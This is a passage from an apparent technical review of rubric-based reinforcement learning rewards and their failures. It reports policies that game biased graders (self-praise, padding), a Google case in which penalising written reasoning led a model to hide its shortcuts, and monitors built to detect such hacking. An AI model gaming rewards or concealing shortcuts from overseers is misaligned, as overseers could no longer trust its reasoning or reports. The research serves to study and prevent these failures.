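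A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" only partly solves this problem. Suppose a rubric has that criterion and nine that reward content, all with equal weight. A short answer that meets five of the nine and makes no mistakes scores 6/10, while a long one that meets eight and makes three mistakes scores 8/10. The criterion is also all or nothing, so mistakes after the first don't lower the score further. And it depends on the grader's judgement of accuracy, which is a weak point even of OpenAI's largest grader.

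The balance of the rubrics is only correlated with the decline in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with more weight on faults to see whether the decline disappeared, and they trained each version only once. When answers to the same question were compared across stages of training, those that met more presence criteria also contained more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false did not change. The extra errors may therefore have come mainly from making more claims.

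The judges without a rubric also had written instructions, which defined the qualities in the table and ranked a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. Most patients would probably agree with that ranking, but it was bound to lower the trained model's scores, and a different instruction might have produced a smaller majority than 78.4%.

The conflict was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and faults carry 22.5% of the weight. Training raised the model's HealthBench score by almost half, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts that did not end in a tie, and their overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. A large gain on HealthBench, like those Gunjal and colleagues reported, can therefore occur without any improvement in a reader's overall opinion.

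### Which shortcuts a model finds first

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance what a grader wrongly favours. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias. One grader scored each answer against its rubric in the usual way. Another looked only for a particular habit and added a bonus if it found it:

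$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the habit and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the policy on the total and tracked the two parts separately. They tried four habits: using certain words, adding phrases of blessing, praising one's own answer, and following a particular layout. For each habit, they did one run on instruction-following tasks and one on HealthBench.

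Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking, in which the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never learned the exploit, probably because it appeared too rarely in answers to that kind of task for training to reinforce it.

The time the policy needed varied widely, and Wang and colleagues could largely explain the variation from the first 60 steps. For each habit, they calculated the odds ratio between having the habit and answering well. If 30% of good answers and 20% of poor ones have a habit, the ratio is (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8), or about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the habit tends to accompany good answers.

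| Task | Habit with a bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the policy adopted habits with higher ratios sooner. As good answers become more common, so do the habits that accompany them, and the policy soon produces those habits often enough for the bonus to take effect. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. It would also help to explain the long medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, since complete answers are usually long and the policy would start producing them early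 in training.

Habits that were harder for the model to produce seemed to spread more slowly. Before training, when Wang and colleagues asked the model for each habit, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. During training, the layout spread much more slowly than the others.

The biased reward affected more than style. Training with an unbiased reward raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These losses don't estimate the effect of ordinary training, because a bonus of 0.5 for a single habit is cruder than anything a developer would knowingly use, and real graders have many smaller biases at once.

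Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could tell from the training records when the hacking began, without knowing which bias they had added. The agent compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what the habit was, and then narrowed down when it appeared. The best version's estimates for the six runs fell outside the researchers' own ranges by a total of 11 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately detected nothing in three of the runs. A single answer that praises itself may just look odd, and the problem shows only when such answers become steadily more common.

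### Dropping criteria at random

A criterion that counts at every training step is a fixed target. Yang and colleagues tried to make it less dependable by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

This is the ordinary rubric formula with an added $m_k$, which is 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 otherwise. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same selected criteria, so their scores remain comparable. At least three criteria always remain, and tests use the full rubric.

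Dropping criteria at random leaves their relative weight unchanged on average, but it makes the reward noisier for some answers than for others. Suppose one answer is 4 points better than its rivals on a single criterion, and another is 1 point better on each of four. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is usually between 1 and 3. The model should therefore learn more steadily from answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not established it as the mechanism.

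They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the answers to prompts from other collections. In medicine, without the remedy, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, every answer reached the maximum length by the end of the run, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

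The table gives the strong grader's scores for the largest model. The late score is an average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped at each step | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late score | Science, best score | Science, late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. In medicine, dropping about 60% lowered the late score to 27.7%, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes a good answer. The opposite approach, giving extra weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differed most, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

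Rubrics often repeat a requirement, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The gains in medicine are less certain than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every version only once. The exception was the four-billion-parameter medical model with half of its criteria dropped, whose late score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another. With no criteria dropped, the model's score was 23.2%. Two runs with the same setup thus differed by 3.1 points, which is more than the largest model's gain in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

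Dropping criteria also slowed the decline without preventing it. The best scores were about the same with or without this remedy, and in science even the model trained with it lost 16 points after its peak. Stopping training at the peak would have worked better than using the remedy and continuing. But to stop there, a developer has to recognise the peak, either with a stronger grader or from a sign like Mahmoud and colleagues' $\Delta$.

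Random selection cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, so if a rubric never mentions padding, padding goes unpenalized at every step. The strong grader in this study also scored answers against the criteria of the test collections, so its scores are of little use for detecting faults those criteria omit. Filling such gaps requires changing the rubric.

### Penalties and what the model admits

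An obvious change is to add penalties for known faults, but a penalty acts only on what the scoring process detects. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. Shortcuts discussed openly in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

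The model could avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut alone or by not writing about it, and training rewarded both equally. A falling count of admitted shortcuts would have looked like success to anyone who read only the reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there. (The Qwen team's monitor was different, since it checked what the coding model did and not what it wrote about it.)

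Anthropic made a similar mistake to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes exposed the model's written reasoning to the training signal, and that this was at least the second such accident at the company. An expert system's rules could be wrong, but nothing rewarded the system for hiding which rules it had used. Penalising a fault during training may teach a model to hide it, and the rubric's designer may then be unable to tell whether the fault is still there.

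### Learned reward models

The same pattern occurs in learned reward models as with written criteria. As Yang and colleagues note, Gao and colleagues had already measured it in 2023. With continued training, true quality rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. DeepSeek limited its use of preference-based rewards for this reason.

The remedies are also related. Researchers have combined the scores of several reward models, averaged the models' weights, and separated out the part of the score that depends on length. Dropping rubric criteria resembles using several reward models, since each subset of criteria scores responses slightly differently, but it does not require training or running more models.

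People who compare two whole answers can object to padding or a false statement without having listed it beforehand, so a reward model trained on their choices can in principle learn to penalise faults that a rubric omits. In practice it may reward padding instead, because reward models tend to favour length. Mahmoud and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all tested only rubrics, so their results cannot show whether rubrics or reward models hold up better under longer training.

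Once something has gone wrong, though, a rubric is easier to inspect and correct, as Gaebler and colleagues' misplaced weight on sycophancy showed. Mahmoud and colleagues could likewise trace undeserved points to criteria that combined two demands, and calculate how little of the rubric's weight was assigned to faults.

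## Rubrics revised while the model trains

A rubric that separates good answers from bad ones can stop doing so as the policy trains and its answers change. Most rubric training compares answers to the same prompt with one another, as DeepSeek-R1's training did, so a criterion has no effect if all of them meet it. Researchers call such a criterion saturated. An expert system's rule, by contrast, stays useful even if it applies to every case.

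Saturation also magnifies the effect of the criteria on which answers still differ. Suppose every answer meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria, and half the answers also meet the tenth, which concerns formatting. The answers score 0.9 or 1.0. The algorithm rescales these scores to −1 and +1, as it would if half the answers had met every criterion and half had met none.

During training, the policy may develop faults that nobody had seen when the rubric was written, like the padding Mahmoud and colleagues found. A fixed rubric can also be too hard at first, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that it can then give an undeveloped policy uniformly low scores.

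### New criteria from pairs of answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, kept a human-written rubric for each prompt and added criteria to it at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares them in eight pairs, one answer from each version. It lists the differences and turns those the rubric does not cover into new weighted criteria.
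3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and the algorithm updates the policy.

The list of new criteria starts empty at the next step. Each new criterion must be based on something in one of the two answers, much as a pathologist using ripple-down rules had to name a difference between two patients.

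In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. Two answers get full marks, though one adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility. Rezaei and colleagues treat the first addition as a merit that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion rewarding that addition would reward a mistake.

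They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,500 general prompts and, separately, on 1,864 prompts written by experts in science and mathematics. The test rubrics contained only human-written criteria. AlpacaEval compares a model's chat answers with another model's, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

| Reward | General prompts, rubric score | AlpacaEval, win rate | Expert prompts, rubric score | GPQA, accuracy |
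|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Fixed rubric, model-written | 58.8 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 36.6 |
| Fixed rubric, human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers added about 2 points to both rubric scores, roughly the same gain as having people rather than a model write the fixed rubric. They also added 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but only 2.4 when the test corrects for answer length. Criteria drawn from single answers raised the rubric scores almost as much but left the model worse at GPQA than before training.

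### Criteria that follow the model's research

DR Tulu is an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, wanted the rubrics used to train it to include facts the model found during training. Before training, a program searched the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 wrote initial criteria from the results. These criteria stayed in the rubric throughout training.

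At each step GPT-4.1 also read the policy's latest answers and search results and proposed positive and negative criteria. The positive ones described strengths or newly found facts, and the negative ones described bad habits, such as copying a source word for word to make the citations look accurate. The program then dropped every added criterion on which all answers scored the same, ranked the rest by the standard deviation of the answers' scores, and kept the top few.

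For a yes-or-no criterion that a share $p$ of the answers meets, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If half the answers copy their sources, a criterion against copying has a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum. If one in eight does, the standard deviation is 0.33, and if none does, it is zero and the criterion is removed. The ranking therefore favours common differences between answers over rare ones, however serious the rare ones are. A criterion may also be deleted just after training against it has corrected a fault, and GPT-4.1 then has to detect the fault again if it returns.

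Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6. When Shao and colleagues left out the evolving criteria, the average on three of these tests fell by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. So the evolving criteria seem to account for a small part of the gain. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, criteria based on search results beat criteria written from memory by 1.1 points.

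In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts. An adapted version of DR Tulu's method, one of their comparisons, scored 70.4, below the 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Their own method replaces a criterion only when every current answer gets full marks on it. Criteria that every answer fails stay, since they may describe something the model still has to learn.

The score rose to 75.8 when the replacements described flaws in the current scripts, compared with 74.0 when they described desirable qualities. Both scores are averages over four training runs. However, competitors adapted the DR Tulu method and may not have got its best results. The advantage of describing flaws makes sense because ordinary rubrics give flaws little weight.

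### Why the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argued that a rubric mainly needs to be accurate about very good answers. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a reward of 0.9 gains about 55 times as much probability as one with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy rarely gives low-scoring answers, so it hardly matters whether the reward ranks them correctly.

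Zhang and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case in which the quality of the original model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.50. With $\beta = 0.1$, their formula gives an average quality of 0.90 after training on a correct reward. The average is still 0.90 if the reward ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, but only 0.60 if it reverses the better half.

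Very good answers are rare in the original model's output, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. A program scores the answers with the current rubric and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then refines the rubric based on what distinguishes them, and the cycle repeats. In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required stating that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did.

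All this happens before training, and the rubric then stays fixed. In the table, "good" answers came from a weaker Gemini model and "great" ones from a stronger one. The win rates are against a stronger version of the trained model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last column shows how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 picked the same answer out of two strong ones, with ties counted as wrong.

| Rubric | Health, win rate | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate | Agreement on strong answers |
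|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 mostly made basic corrections in response to good pairs, but more often split criteria or demanded better evidence in response to great pairs. In longer runs, models trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the best refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training.

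GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to test how well a rubric could convey one judge's preferences. The win rates therefore cannot show whether those preferences are right. The rise on HealthBench is better evidence, since physicians wrote its criteria.

### Splitting and filtering criteria

A rubric can also make a grader worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a study from Meta, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers to difficult questions. It chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with a rubric that a model had written from the question alone. The second result is worse than guessing, which would get half right, unless many of the failures were ties. Letting the model see sample answers before writing the rubric raised accuracy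 to 66.8%.

Shen and colleagues then refined the criteria in a loop. A model reads eight sample answers, proposes criteria, and splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet. One filter discards new criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another discards those that repeat existing criteria. The loop stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to 20.

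Many of the finer criteria overlap, so the last step adjusts the weights:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how strongly the verdicts on different criteria vary together, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is uncorrelated with both, and all three have equal variances, the first two each get a weight of about 0.75 and the third gets 1. MYCIN made no such adjustment when two rules relied on related evidence. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires many graded answers, but nobody has to say which answers are better.

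The refined rubrics were right 70.0% of the time with equal weights and 73.3% with adjusted weights. The source of the sample answers mattered more than the weights. Accuracy fell to 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote rubrics from its own answers alone, but was 72.4% when it used only Gemini's. A model seems to be poor at finding what its own answers lack.

The rubrics also worked as rewards. On the hard part of HealthBench, the better of the two trained models gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. However, if the weak model is better in some respect, such as brevity, the filter will discard a sound criterion for that quality because it looks wrong.

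### A separate overall score and exact checks

A judge who looks at a whole answer may notice a fault that no criterion mentions. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, therefore combined a rubric with two other scores:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

The rubric score $s_r$ comes from criteria that GPT-5 writes from the prompt. Small programs check exact requirements, such as word limits and required phrases, and the code score $s_c$ is the share met. The overall score $s_g$ comes from a grader that rates the answer without the rubric, and $\alpha$ sets how much that rating counts. If a prompt has no exact requirements, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1 + \alpha$.

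The researchers first tested how well each combination ranked existing answers, then used it as a reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model. IFEval tests how well a model follows exact instructions, and WritingBench tests how well it writes.

| Reward | Ranking answers | IFEval after training | WritingBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
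| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the overall score to the rubric greatly improved the ranking but did little for training. Code helped training much more than ranking, perhaps because a policy has many chances during training to exploit a grader that miscounts words. A reward model trained on preferences raised the WritingBench score to 58.7, slightly higher than the rubric alone did, but lowered the IFEval score to 56.1.

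Weng and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ steadily during training, on the intuition that an overall judgement helps most early on. They did not test other schedules. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest a reason to increase $\alpha$ instead, since the faults their rubrics missed grew as training went on.

### Learning what a criterion reveals

Yazdani and colleagues changed how the verdicts count and left the criteria alone. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows a model from educational testing:

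$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ meets criterion } j) = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the answer's overall quality, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The reward is the most probable value of $z_i$, given the answer's verdicts and a prior that most answers are near average.

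For example, two criteria might both have $a = 1$, with $b = 0$ for the easier one and $b = 2$ for the harder one. With a standard normal prior, an answer that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of 0.43, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets 0.61. An equally weighted sum would give both answers the same score.

A four-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher on the criteria than one trained on the usual weighted sum. The method can also choose the most informative criteria to grade. With only half the criteria graded, the model scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum with all of them graded. Each version was trained only once.

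The drawback is that a specialist's weights no longer affect the reward. Advice to seek urgent care for a very young baby may be easy to give, but omitting it is worse than omitting a difficult detail about dosage. The model also assumes that every criterion measures the same underlying quality, which is doubtful when completeness and brevity conflict.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method designed to find loopholes in a rubric before a policy does. One language model writes an answer meant to score full marks despite a serious defect. A grader confirms the score, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

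In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital. The repaired rubric also checks the location, which closes that loophole but no others.

Across nine sets of paired answers, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. Like the experts who corrected PUFF and MYCIN, the model found more flaws in a rubric when it had a concrete case to examine. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

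As rewards, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. They were still best on every measure that corrected for length or style, which suggests that the policies had not simply learned to write longer answers.

### What models save and what they miss

In most of these methods, specialists write nothing during training. Models propose the criteria, set or fit the weights, and check the answers. This removes most of the labour that made expert rubrics expensive, and makes it practical to revise thousands of rubrics as a policy improves. When DR Tulu's developers replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the small model they had started from, the result after 1,000 steps was only 1.3 points lower.

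The saving carries a risk that the writer and the grader share a mistaken belief. If both wrongly think that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, a criterion based on that belief will look sound and the grader will apply it consistently. Shen and colleagues' result with GPT-4o's own answers suggests that using different models helps, but different models can still share mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade answers to help choose a reliable grader, but only on the original human-written criteria, and graders were less accurate on the expert prompts.

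*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested generated rubrics on tasks that nobody could complete from the evidence supplied, so an honest answer had to say so. On 45 cases selected to be difficult, even the best model's rubrics rewarded dishonest answers 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims never did. The exact rate is unreliable, since one model's rate ranged from 33% to 76% depending on how the researchers set up the checker.

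Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure. As Chen and colleagues note, a higher score late in training may reflect a different standard instead of a better model. A developer still needs a test that stays the same throughout training.

### Checking revisions against old answers

Ripple-down rules stored the case behind each rule so that an expert adding an exception could avoid changing that case's result. Most of the methods here have no such safeguard. Rezaei and colleagues discard their new criteria after each step, and DR Tulu tests its criteria only on the latest answers. Tian and colleagues rescore the current answers after a change, but not earlier ones. *Chasing the Tail* rescores its whole pool in each round, but only to choose the next pair. RubricArmor keeps a record of past attacks for the repairing model to consult, but regrades only the newest.

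*Mubric* (2026) comes closer. It grades a reference answer and a deliberately damaged copy before and after a rubric revision. In one example, both answers scored 100 before the revision. Afterward, the reference still scored 100, while the damaged copy fell to 82.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can make a rubric worse when they review it without labelled examples. The study used rubrics for grading security reports. One hand-written rubric passed 97% of correct reports, but the reviewing model added requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on fixing the problems, and the revised rubric passed only 6% of them. Another review deleted a broad check for missing risks because it was "vague". Before the deletion, the rubric caught every report that omitted a risk its author had not anticipated. Afterwards, it caught between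 8% and 25% of them.

Of 186 checks that the models deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct answer. The researchers then screened revisions with a gate that retested each one on old reports labelled "pass" or "fail", protected checks learned from the labels, and measured what each check contributed. On new cases, the gate kept nine of ten deteriorating series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality.

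The gate needed only 36 labelled reports, so it would take far less of a specialist's work than writing a rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested it on grading rubrics but did not train a policy on them. Old answers should also be useful in training, because if a revision lets an old mistake score well again, training would reward the policy for repeating it.
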